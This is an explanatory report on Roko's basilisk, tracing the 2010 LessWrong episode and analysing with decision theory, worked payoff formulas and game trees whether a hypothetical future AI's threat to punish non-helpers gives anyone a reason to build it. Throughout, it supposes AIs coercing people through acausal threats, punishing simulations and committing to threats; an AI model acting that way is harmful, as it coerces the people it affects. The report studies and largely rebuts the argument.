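# Whether threats by a hypothetical future AI give people a reason to build it

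## The threat and the ideas needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful artificial intelligence that does not exist and may never exist. In the thought experiment, this AI, once built, would punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. The punishment would be meant to give people who foresaw it a reason to help, so that the AI would be built sooner. This report calls any AI of this kind a threatening AI. It cannot communicate with anyone alive today, so any pressure on people to help has to come from their own guesses about how it would behave. An acausal threat is a threat meant to work in this way, through the target's prediction of the threatener, with no message or causal influence passing between them.

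The idea comes from a post of 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The user Roko titled it "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account of the affair. The post imagined a benevolent AI that pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that would serve human goals while leaving room for moral progress. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's own history of the episode, Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself in advance to punishing potential donors who knew about risks to human survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The reasoning was utilitarian. People die every day whom the AI could have saved, so a threat that made it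 arrive sooner might do more good than harm, however unjust it was. People who had never heard of the risks would go unpunished. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of that design. The name "basilisk" came later, from a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that harms whoever sees it. It was applied to the argument because merely reading it supposedly put the reader in danger.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within four hours and banned the subject from the site. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but he feared that somebody might repair the argument, he saw no benefit in spreading it, and Roko had mentioned a person who was having nightmares about it. Other websites took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users could not correct this on their own site. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*,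 announced that the ban was over and noted that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning in 2010. Yudkowsky had written the year before that, as far as he knew, the basilisk does not work and has never hurt anyone in the way Roko described. In a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community that RationalWiki reports, 331 of 1,606 respondents had felt some anxiety about it, though 189 of those added that they worry about everything. The respondents selected themselves, so the share in the wider readership could be quite different.

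### Three questions that popular accounts run together

Roko made a conditional claim, that a certain kind of AI would punish people who did not help create it, and treated this as an objection to the AI. Many later writers retold the claim as advice to help. Bensinger says they confused "P implies Q" with "P; therefore Q", since a person who accepts the first may well reject P. The same confusion still appears in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), an essay hostile to the AI industry, which describes the punishment and in the next sentence gives "the wise course of action" as helping to bring the AI into existence.

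Whether that step is sound depends on three questions. The first is whether the AI, once built, would carry out the punishment, which depends on its goals, its design, and what it could gain by harming people for choices they had already made. The second is whether the threat gives one person, deciding now, a reason to help. The answer depends on the AI's likely conduct, the chance that anyone builds it, what the person would give up by helping, and the correct theory of rational choice. The third is whether people as a group should build such an AI. This differs from the second question because a group deciding together cannot treat its members' choices as fixed, the way an individual can treat other people's. Defector also raises this last question, objecting that the thought experiment leaves no room for people to decide collectively against a technology that could destroy them.

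Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. An AI certain to punish gives a person very little reason to help if it will almost certainly never exist. A threat that is probably empty can still move someone to act if the harm is large enough, just as most people take a small risk of fire seriously. Every member of a group can also have a private reason to help build something that all of them would prefer not to have.

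### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The theory of rational choice matters because an acausal threat relies on prediction, and philosophers disagree about how a prediction of one's act should bear on the act. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has now gone away and nothing the agent does will alter the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs this way:

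| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* puts the method concretely: imagine being told that you had made each choice in turn, work out what you would then believe about the world, and pick the choice that makes the best news. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor is right 99% of the time. News that the agent took one box therefore makes it 99% likely that the box was full:

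- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box by a wide margin. With these payoffs, the two options break even when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, so the theory still recommends one box if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory holds that one should choose the act whose effects are expected to be best. Taking one box does not put money in it. The calculation must therefore use the same chance of a full box for both acts, whatever the agent takes that chance to be. Suppose she thinks it is even:

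- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000.
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, whatever probability she uses in place of the even chance. Causal theorists think evidential reasoners mistake a sign of a good outcome for a way to bring it about. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does not affect the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the distinction between the two theories in 1978. According to the Alignment Forum, the causal theory was originally devised to justify taking both boxes.

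The obvious complaint against causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some of them add that it would be sensible to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, even though taking one box afterwards remains a mistake. Evidential decision theory has its own embarrassment in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner gives up an enjoyable habit there to avoid receiving bad news about a lesion that she either has or lacks already. (Some versions of the theory escape this result.)

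Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 31% of the 1,071 respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. A person wondering about the threatening AI therefore cannot rely on an agreed theory, although the view most specialists favour gives predictions the least weight.

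Under logical decision theories (the main ones are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever something runs or predicts that procedure. The agent should therefore take only one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor used a model of the agent's reasoning. It should smoke in the lesion case, because the lesion does not involve a model of its reasoning.

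All these theories give the same advice in ordinary situations. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the advice differs when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause.

### Threats, promises and warnings

Suppose a neighbour wants a parking space kept clear. "Park there and I'll have your car towed" is a threat because the neighbour commits to imposing a harm if the driver does not comply, in order to change what the driver does. "Leave it free and I'll give you twenty dollars" is a promise because it offers a benefit if the driver complies. "That spot floods when it rains" is a warning. The driver may park elsewhere in all three cases, but the spot floods whether or not anyone wants to influence drivers.

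A useful way to tell a threat from a warning is to ask whether the harm would still come if the speaker had no hope of affecting the listener's choice. If it would, the statement is a warning. An AI whose goals happened to favour harming people would call only for warnings, because those goals would explain the harm without a theory of incentives. Roko's AI means people well and would punish them only to encourage help, so the prospect of its punishment is a threat.

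That raises the problem of follow-through, which means carrying out a threat or promise after the other party has acted. A warning needs none, since the rain will fall anyway, but threats and promises both do. The difficulty is easiest to see with a promise. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value the rescue at $1,000,000, so it is worth far more to the traveller than the fee. Yet once in the city, a traveller who follows causal decision theory gains nothing by paying. Evidential decision theory also advises against paying, because she already knows she is safe and would learn only that she was $1,000 poorer. A traveller who foresees this cannot honestly say that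 she will pay, so the driver detects the lie and leaves her in the desert.

Someone who makes a promise has to keep it once the other party has done what was asked and wants the money. Threats raise the same problem when they fail. After the other party has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the refusal. A neighbour who would have to pay the towing company may prefer to let the matter drop, and if the driver knows this, the threat has little effect from the start.

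People get round the difficulty with a commitment, an arrangement that makes follow-through certain or likely even when it no longer benefits them. A signed contract can do this, as can a reputation that the person needs to protect, and perhaps a machine's design could too. According to LessWrong, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, even if doing so would leave it worse off. But this ability doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to use it, and an agent that honours its own bargains need not give in to other people's threats.

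### Six symbols and a mayor

Giving each chance and loss in these arguments its own letter makes them easier to keep apart. For example, a restaurant owner lives in a town where a vindictive candidate is running for mayor. People say that if she wins, she will delay permits for businesses that did not donate to her campaign. The owner also expects her to govern badly. The figures in this example are invented.

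| Symbol | Meaning for the threatening AI | In the mayor's case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the AI comes to exist if this person does not help | chance that she wins without the owner's donation | 0.4 |
| d | how much this person's help raises that chance | how much the donation raises her chance of winning | 0.001 |
| f | chance of follow-through if the AI exists | chance that, as mayor, she punishes non-donors | 0.25 |
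| L | loss from punishment | cost of the delayed permits | $20,000 |
| c | cost of helping | the donation | $500 |
| V | value to this person of the AI's existence, apart from any punishment or reward | what her term is worth to the owner, permits aside | −$3,000 |

If the owner gives nothing, the chance of being punished is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, so the expected loss on $20,000 is $2,000. If she would spare donors as mayor, a $500 donation removes that loss. The donation also makes an unwelcome mayor slightly more likely, at an expected cost of 0.001 × $3,000, or $3. On these numbers, donating leaves the owner $1,497 better off. This result depends heavily on f, the chance of follow-through. If f were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the expected loss from giving nothing would be only $400, which is less than the donation, so donating would no longer be worthwhile.

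The example also shows how the private question and the collective one can have opposite answers. Suppose the town has 600 such owners and the effects of their donations add up. If none of them gives, each faces an expected loss of $3,200, made up of $2,000 from punishment and $1,200 from the 0.4 chance of a bad mayor. If all of them give, her victory is certain, and each loses $500 to the donation and $3,000 to her term, for a total of $3,500. Each owner had a sound reason to donate, but their expected loss is $300 higher than if none of them had.

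The restaurant owner can estimate p from polls and f from the candidate's past conduct. Nobody has comparable evidence for a threatening AI, so any estimate of p or f is a guess, and multiplying it by a large L does not make it more reliable. Roko's version also drops the assumption that a modest contribution is enough to avoid punishment. His AI would punish even donors who gave less than everything they could spare, so c becomes a person's whole disposable income.

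## The case that fear of punishment is an ordinary causal reason to help

A person who accepts causal decision theory can still have a reason to help a threatening AI, even though the theory gives predictions little weight. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which acts before the agent chooses, the AI would act afterwards and treat people according to whether they had helped. How it treated her would therefore be an effect of her choice, and causal decision theory takes such effects into account.

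A LessWrong user called DanArmak made this argument in *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 discussion that began when a webcomic mentioned Roko's basilisk. Other users were discussing an AI that would reward the people who had helped it, and DanArmak asked why anyone called this acausal. If somebody buys shares in a company that then builds an AI, and the AI works for the company's good, the shareholders benefit, and no new theory of choice is needed to explain the purchase. DanArmak then considered an AI that was likely to conquer the world and transfer all wealth to its builders. A person would want to be one of the builders, on a plain calculation of expected value, and would have a further reason to join them if the AI would also harm everybody else.

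Another user, JoshuaFox, replied that the comparison leaves out the law. A shareholder gets her money because courts enforce her rights, and the courts act as a commitment for people who cannot inspect one another's intentions. An AI that does not yet exist has signed no contract, and it would gain nothing by rewarding help it had already received. An AI that cared about all of humanity might spread its efforts evenly. JoshuaFox thought that explaining why such an AI would reward anyone for helping required acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate because each can model the other.

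DanArmak answered that the commitment is made by the people who design the AI, not by the AI itself. Like any tool, an AI would do what it was built to do, whether that was rewarding its builders or punishing everyone else. On this account, people join the project because they fear that others will finish it without them. DanArmak said this applies only if a person has a valid reason to fear that somebody else will build the AI and has no other means of preventing it. DanArmak also saw no strong reason to believe that anyone was going to build such an AI.

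This is a fair answer to JoshuaFox, but it makes the argument depend on engineers deciding to include the punishment, and it doesn't explain why they would. Somebody who fears losing a race to a punishing AI would be just as safe if she finished first with an AI that punished nobody, so her fear gives her a reason only to be on the winning side. If the engineers want the punishment as a recruiting tool, they can announce it now, and the case becomes ordinary extortion by human beings. The argument therefore explains why a frightened person might join a project that was already under way and likely to succeed, but not how the project got started.

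### What the threat is worth to one person

The symbols from the mayor example can show how strong a reason the argument gives someone to help. We assume for now that the AI always spares people who helped.

If the person does not help, the AI comes to exist with probability p. Its existence is worth V to her, and with probability f it then follows through and costs her L. Her expected result is

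pV − pfL.

If she helps, she pays c, the AI comes to exist with probability p + d, and it leaves her alone. Her expected result is

(p + d)V − c.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the causal gain from helping:

**dV + pfL − c**

Causal decision theory recommends helping when this sum is above zero. The restaurant owner's sum had the same form: −$3 + $2,000 − $500 = $1,497.

The middle term, pfL, is the threat's contribution and equals its leverage, the largest sacrifice a person would rationally make because of the threat. The term is proportional to p, so if the AI is twice as likely to exist without her help, the threat's leverage doubles. It does not contain d, the amount by which her help raises the AI's probability, because the AI spares her in the extra cases where it exists only because she helped. Her help protects her in the cases where the AI would have existed anyway,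 which have probability p.

Leverage is therefore greatest over people who face an AI that will exist whatever they do, and zero when the AI will not exist without them. The share purchase works in much the same way. A small investor buys because she expects the company to do well without her and wants to be among the owners when it does, not because her $20 will rescue it. A $20 share that pays $100 if the company succeeds and nothing otherwise is worth buying when the chance of success is above 0.2.

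The threat gives the same threshold if L = 1000, f = 0.1 and c = 20, with L and c in whatever units the person uses to compare them. This assumes that d and V are close to zero, so dV is negligible. The figures are invented, like the mayor's.

| p | Threat term, pfL | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | +30 |
| 1 | 100 | +80 |

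Helping is worthwhile only if p exceeds c ÷ (fL), which is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. When dV is too large to ignore, the break-even probability is (c − dV) ÷ (fL). A person who expects the AI to be bad for her even if it never punishes her has a negative V, so her break-even probability is higher. If d = 0.001 and V = −5000, for example, dV is −5 and p must exceed 0.25.

The threshold is very sensitive to f. If f is 0.05 instead of 0.1, p has to exceed 0.4. If f is 0.02, helping breaks even only when p is 1, and if f is any lower, helping is never worthwhile. There are good reasons to think f is low. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, show that an AI's threats have the same problem of follow-through as a neighbour's.

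The size of the demand matters as much. Since fL is 100, a demand for more than 100 is not worth meeting even if the AI is certain to exist. Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income.

### Three assumptions inside f and L

The formula above treats helpers as completely safe. Suppose instead that the AI would punish a helper with some smaller probability g, because she gave too little, or backed the wrong part of the project, or because its builders made a mistake. The gain from helping becomes

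dV + p(f − g)L − dgL − c.

If the AI is built, her money now lowers her chance of punishment only by the difference between f and g. If g is 0.05 and d is close to zero, the break-even probability doubles to 0.4. If g equals f, helping does not protect her at all, and Roko's AI would come close to this for anyone who gave a moderate amount. The difference she makes, d, now also counts against helping, because she makes it slightly more likely that an AI exists which may punish her anyway.

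The AI would also have to find out who helped. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user Horosphere that defends taking the threat seriously, suggests that the AI might search the internet for evidence of people who had thought about it and defied it. It might also simulate typical people, or whole classes of people, thinking the matter through. Only the search fits the causal argument well, because an AI that relied on simulations of typical people would judge a given person the same way whether or not she had donated. A contribution would therefore protect the contributor only if it left evidence that survived until the AI existed.

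The person threatened may not be the one who bears the loss. If the AI arrives after she has died, it can punish only a copy or simulation of her. People disagree about whether harm to a copy is harm to oneself, and decision theory does not settle the matter. A commenter in *Todays xkcd* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that timeless decision theory is "completely agnostic" about questions of this kind. Someone who does not regard a copy as herself may still care what happens to it, as she would about a stranger, but her own L is zero, so she has no selfish reason to help. This problem is easy to miss in the share comparison, because dividends normally go to the person who bought the shares.

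These three points don't refute the causal argument, but they lower the numbers used in it. Anyone who sets f = 0.1 has in effect already resolved all three in the argument's favour.

### When one person's help decides the outcome

Imagine an engineer without whom the threatening AI can never exist. Perhaps she alone understands a necessary part of the design and nobody will ever rediscover it. For her, p is 0 and d is 1. She is pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether the AI gets built. The gain from helping is

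1 × V + 0 × fL − c = V − c.

The threat no longer affects the calculation, because if she refuses, there is no AI to punish her. This is true however large L is, and even if the AI would be certain to follow through. If V is −500 and c is 20, helping leaves her 520 worse off. If V is +500, she gains 480 by helping, but her reason is that she wants the AI to exist, and she would have had that reason even if it had never threatened anybody.

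Few people are in her position, but the same logic applies to others to a lesser degree. The chance that the AI exists with a person's help is p + d, which can't exceed 1. So p is at most 1 − d, and the threat's leverage is at most (1 − d)fL. With fL still at 100, a person whose help raises the AI's chances by 0.5 faces leverage of at most 50. If their help raises the chances by 0.9, the limit is 10, which is less than the cost of 20. When d is above 0.8, the threat isn't worth obeying at that cost, whatever the value of p.

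This makes the threat an odd way to recruit people, because it gives the strongest reason to help to bystanders, whose help changes almost nothing, and the weakest to anyone the project cannot do without. It might still be useful to an AI if it persuaded many bystanders at once, since small contributions can add up, as the 600 restaurant owners' donations did. Each person's p would then depend partly on what the others decided.

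For almost everyone, p and d are both too small for fear of punishment to outweigh the cost of helping. If p is one in a million, pfL is 0.0001, while the cost is 20.

### An AI that only wants to arrive sooner

The engineer's case suggests a way out for everybody. If people refuse to help, the AI never exists, and they have nothing to fear. Two users in *Todays xkcd*, bogus and wedrifid, argued along these lines. A third, Jiro, replied that they had misread Roko's scenario. Roko's AI did not need people's help to exist, and its threat was meant to make them bring it about sooner. If they refused, it would still exist somewhat later and could punish them then.

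In the same thread, the user RowanE had quantified the benevolent AI's motive by citing the roughly 150,000 people who die every day. At that rate, a donor who brought the AI's arrival forward by one minute would save about 104 lives, so even very small contributions would matter to it.

In this variant p is close to 1 and helping hardly changes it. The term dV is replaced by the value to the person of the AI arriving earlier, which is close to zero if the date changes very little. Her gain from helping is then fL − c. With the same figures that is 100 − 20, or 80, and helping is worthwhile as long as f is above 0.02. This is the strongest form of the causal argument because she can't dismiss the threat on the grounds that the AI probably won't exist. If somebody knew that such an AI was coming and had a one-in-ten chance of following through, and if helping required little of her and reliably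 protected her from punishment, then according to causal decision theory she should help.

The weak point is the assumption that p is close to 1. Here p is the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping, and an extremely capable AI need not do that. Suppose that a person puts the chance of a superhuman AI at 0.9 and thinks that one in a thousand such AIs would be threatening. Her p is 0.0009, and the threat term is 0.09, less than a two-hundredth of the cost. To reach the threshold of 0.2, she would have to believe that more than 22% of superhuman AIs would be threatening. Almost no one who finds the "sooner" variant frightening has reasons for a figure that high. Many people think it very likely that somebody will build an extremely capable AI, and because the word "AI" covers both kinds, they have become just as confident about the threatening kind.

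Even Horosphere considers Roko's original, benevolent AI unlikely to exist. The 2026 post replaces it with an AI whose goals depend on its own existence. This AI may be more plausible, but it doesn't have the motive of saving 150,000 lives a day, and it needs a separate estimate of p.

RowanE argued that a benevolent AI that wanted lives saved early would have no reason to insist on help for itself in particular. It should be satisfied with people who helped any project to build a friendly AI, including projects that promised never to create a punishing one. Another user, ChristianKl, doubted that a project could be sure of keeping such a promise. If RowanE is right, a person who accepts every step of the argument can still meet the AI's demand by backing a project that rules out punishment. The threat would then be a reason to help build a friendly AI, but not specifically one that makes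 threats.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

A defender of the argument can stop claiming that p is high and argue for a larger L instead. The formula multiplies the two, so a large enough loss makes up for any probability above zero. To justify a sacrifice of c, L has to be at least c ÷ (pf). If p is one in a million and f is 0.1, that comes to 200 million. Someone who expects a severe enough punishment will put L above that.

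Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging. It descends from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as though God exists because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The mugging doesn't need an infinite reward. Yudkowsky described it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger keeps raising the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Miller and colleagues give a version with a threat. A stranger tells an AI that cares only about paperclips that he controls an infinite universe and will wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that he means it could be enough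 to make the AI comply.

Almost everyone agrees that Pascal's reasoning is mistaken when he hands over his wallet. A person who reasons this way can lose everything she owns to anyone willing to name large numbers. There is less agreement about which step in the reasoning is wrong.

One remedy is to hold that a person's utility (how good or bad an outcome is for her) is bounded, so that further harm can bring her closer to some worst level but never past it. Suppose the worst level is a loss of one million on the scale where helping is a loss of 20. The threat term then can't exceed p × 0.1 × 1,000,000, so helping is worthwhile only if p is above 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Threats less likely than that don't make helping worthwhile, however large the punishment.

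Bounded utility has its own problem. For someone close to the limit, doubling the harm would make hardly any difference, which many people find hard to accept when the harm is suffering. The break-even probability also depends on where the limit lies, and nobody has a principled way of setting that limit. With a limit of ten million, the break-even probability drops to one in 50,000. Bounding utility keeps the argument from applying to every conceivable threat, but this threat may still give someone with a very high limit a reason to help.

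Another remedy is to let f depend on L. A defender who raises L and leaves f unchanged assumes that an AI is just as likely to impose a punishment a thousand times larger. The larger punishment would take more resources, and the AI would need some reason to spend them on one person's past conduct. A threat only has to be worse than complying, so an AI interested in incentives has no reason to impose a punishment far beyond that. Suppose that f falls in proportion as L rises, from 0.1 at a loss of 1000 to 0.0001 at a loss of one million. Then fL stays at 100, and the break-even p stays at 0.2. If f falls faster than that, larger imagined punishments put less pressure on a person than smaller ones do. f need not fall this quickly, but anyone who wants to raise L has to say what happens to f, and defenders of the argument seldom do.

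The threatening AI also differs from Bostrom's mugger, who states his offer. No AI has announced a punishment, so the person has to choose the figure for L herself, and if the product is too small to justify helping, she can choose a larger one. Because she can adjust the calculation until it favors helping, its result is not evidence that she should help.

Horosphere denies that the threatening AI is a case of Pascal's mugging. The mugger's powers could come from anywhere, whereas the AI would originate on the same planet as the person it threatened, perhaps within a few decades, and would be causally connected to her. This is a reasonable argument for a higher p, since an AI that people might build deserves more credence than a stranger with magical powers. But Horosphere does not go on to rely on a reasonably high p. Near the end of the post, Horosphere imagines someone who gives the AI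 a probability of 0.1% and ignores it, and argues that she has made a mistake because nothing matters more than avoiding a sufficiently severe punishment.

At a probability of 0.1%, with L at 1000, the expected loss is 1 even if follow-through is certain. To justify a cost of 20, L would have to be at least 20,000, or 200,000 with f back at 0.1. The conclusion comes from the size of the loss, as it does in the mugging. If avoiding a severe enough punishment outweighed everything else at any probability, the person would also have to obey every other punisher she could imagine, including some who would forbid what this one demands.

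### Rival AIs with opposite demands

The argument from inconsistent revelations, a long-standing objection to Pascal's wager, is that more than one religion threatens unbelievers, so a person who worships one god to be safe may offend another. In *Todays xkcd*, AmagicalFishy asked why this argument did not also dispose of the basilisk. One can just as easily imagine an AI that rewards everyone who did not help create the basilisk. Why should the punishing AI count for more than the endless alternatives?

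RowanE replied that people know something about future AIs, because humans would build them and do not choose designs at random. The uncertainty is great, but not so great that for every AI with one goal, an AI with the opposite goal must be equally likely.

The formula can accommodate both of them. Suppose that a rival AI would punish people for helping the first one, and label the two AIs 1 and 2. With d close to zero, the gain from helping the first is

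p₁f₁L₁ − p₂f₂L₂ − c.

Only the difference between the two products counts. Suppose f is 0.1 and L is 1000 for both AIs, the cost is 20, and the first AI has a probability of 0.3:

| Probability of the rival | Difference between the threat terms | Gain from helping the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +10 |
| 0.05 | 25 | +5 |
| 0.15 | 15 | −5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −20 |

RowanE is right that the threats need not cancel exactly, but the objection can succeed without that. The rival only has to bring the difference between the two threats below the burden of helping. In the third row, the rival is only half as likely as the first AI, and helping is already not worthwhile.

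When the probabilities are very small and the losses very large, whether a person should help or keep well away depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Suppose the first AI has a probability of two in a million, the rival has one in a million, and L is a billion for both. The threat terms are 200 and 100, and helping comes out 80 ahead. If the two probabilities are swapped, helping comes out 120 behind. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two, or even a thousand. If she has no more reason to favor one AI than the other, the threat terms cancel, leaving only what she would give up by helping. If she thinks one is slightly more likely, a large L turns that small difference into an overwhelming reason to help or not to help, which ought to make her suspicious of the method.

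Horosphere argues that an AI is much more likely to want to exist than to want not to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that exists. An AI with almost any goal would therefore have some reason to favour the people who helped to build it. If that is correct, punishment for not helping is more probable than punishment for helping, and the two risks do not cancel.

This reply is sound for an AI that punishes its own creators for creating it, and a person can reasonably give that possibility little weight. But a rival AI can want to exist and, for that reason, want nobody to build a competitor first. The more common the wish to exist, the more AIs have a motive to oppose one another. Horosphere's premise that AIs would want to exist therefore implies the rivals that the conclusion needs to exclude.

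Suppose that a threatening AI will exist with probability 0.3, and that only one project could produce it. With the usual figures, helping that project avoids an expected loss of 30 and itself involves a loss of 20, for a net gain of 10. Now suppose that three competing projects could each produce such an AI with probability 0.1, that at most one will succeed, and that each AI would punish anybody who had not helped it. The total danger is the same, but helping one project removes only a third of it, so the result is 10 − 20, a net loss of 10. Helping all three would mean a loss of 60 to avoid an expected loss of 30, even if none of the AIs punished the person for helping its competitors. If ten projects shared the same total probability equally, helping one would avoid an expected loss of only 3, at a loss of 20. A person may therefore be quite sure that some threatening AI is on the way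 and still have no reason to help any particular one, because she can't tell which it will be.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* discusses a version of this objection from another LessWrong user, interstice, who suggested that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence over people that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any of them. Some would even have an incentive to punish people for giving in to the others. Horosphere answers that AIs able to compete in this way should also be able to cooperate, and would do better if they did. They might all adopt a single policy of punishing anyone who had helped none of them. The three projects would then count as one, and the gain from helping would return to +10.

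It isn't obvious why the possible AIs would settle on that policy. People's help affects which of them gets built, and they disagree about which one that should be, so they might as easily agree to leave people alone. They would also have to reach their agreement without ever meeting, since at most one of them gets built in this example. That one would be using its resources to punish people on behalf of AIs that never existed, in return for what those AIs would have done in its place. This is acausal cooperation, which the 2014 argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

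## The case that the threat is empty because carrying it out gains the AI nothing

The causal case for helping depends on f, the chance that the AI would follow through, and the worked examples mostly set it at 0.1. LessWrong's users objected in 2010 that an AI of the kind Roko described would have no reason to follow through at all. The objection has five steps:

1. The AI cannot punish anyone until it exists.
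2. By then people have already helped or refused. Nothing the AI does can change their choices or bring its own creation forward.
3. Punishment uses resources. The AI has to find out who refused and then spend effort on them that could have served its goals.
4. An AI that follows causal decision theory compares the effects of punishing people with the effects of leaving them alone. Punishing costs it something and gains it nothing, so it leaves them alone.
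5. People who can work this out in advance expect no punishment, so the threat gives them no reason to help.

The causal argument for helping to build the AI relies on the same theory of choice. A person who follows causal decision theory has a reason to help only if she expects to face an AI that reasons differently from her or gains something by punishing her.

### Solving the game backwards

Game theorists call a threat of this kind non-credible. In his 1956 article *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from threats that merely report the speaker's own incentives, such as a firm's threat to cut its price if a competitor does. A driver who threatens to bump any car that does not give way, by contrast, has no wish to do it either beforehand or afterwards. He may still have a reason to bind himself to do it, because if the threat succeeds, he gets what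 he wants without having to carry it out.

Suppose the AI will exist whatever one particular person does. Helping would be a loss of 20 for her, and punishment would be a loss of 1000. On the AI's own scale, her help is a gain of 10 and punishing her is a loss of 1.

```
Person
├── helps ................ person −20,    AI +10
└── refuses, then the AI
    ├── punishes her ..... person −1000,  AI −1
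    └── leaves her alone . person 0,      AI 0
```

The AI chooses last, so the solution to the game starts with its choice. If she has refused, the AI loses 1 by punishing her and nothing by leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone. She knows this, so she refuses, because helping would lose her 20 and refusing loses her nothing.

The game has another possible outcome, in which the AI plans to punish anyone who refuses, and she helps because she expects it to. Neither could do better by changing plans alone. She would lose 1000 instead of 20, and the AI loses nothing by its plan, since her help means it never has to punish her. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and this is the one Roko's basilisk describes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that a Nash equilibrium only requires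 players to choose well on the path that play takes, so it can rest on threats that they would never carry out. Schelling's work on commitment inspired Reinhard Selten to devise a stricter test in 1965, called subgame perfection. It requires the plans to be in equilibrium from every later point in the game as well, including points that play never reaches. This test rules out the basilisk's equilibrium because, once she has refused, the AI would do better not to punish her.

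The AI would do better if it could give up the option of leaving her alone. She would then lose 1000 if she refused and 20 if she helped, so she would help. In Schelling's account, a commitment works by leaving the other party with the last chance to avoid the harm. A driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver sees this and has to yield. A general burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. Both act while the other side can still respond, and both let it see what they have done.

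A threatener normally commits before the target chooses, but the threatening AI can act only after people's chance to help build it has passed, so it chooses last. It also can't show them beforehand that it is committed to carrying out the threat. Schelling pointed out that threats depend on communication, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar game between an AI and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. She ignores its threat because she sees that the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out. They suggest that the AI could make its threat believable by rewriting its own goals so that it would strongly dislike breaking its word. This helps only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can see, at least in part, that its goals have changed. Alice might be able to see this because she lives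 alongside the AI, but nobody can inspect the goals of an AI that does not exist yet. Miller and colleagues also expect that an AI which quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would not change its goals, because it would not need to win anyone over.

### Builders, grudges and reputations

Backward reasoning shows that an AI will not punish people if it follows causal decision theory and gains nothing from punishing them. It doesn't show that f is zero, because the AI might follow a different decision theory or gain something from punishment.

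The builders might program the AI to punish, as DanArmak supposed. They would then be the ones making the threat, and the AI would be their instrument, much like the agent in Schelling's article whose pay depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the further losses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, since they can act on complex conditions that are hard to write into a contract. The AI could not have made this commitment before it existed, but the builders could make it now if they convinced people of it. However, the builders also lack a reason to follow through. By the time they finish the AI, they have already received all the help they are going to get. Adding the punishment would take extra work and make enemies for them, so they can leave it out unless something binds them.

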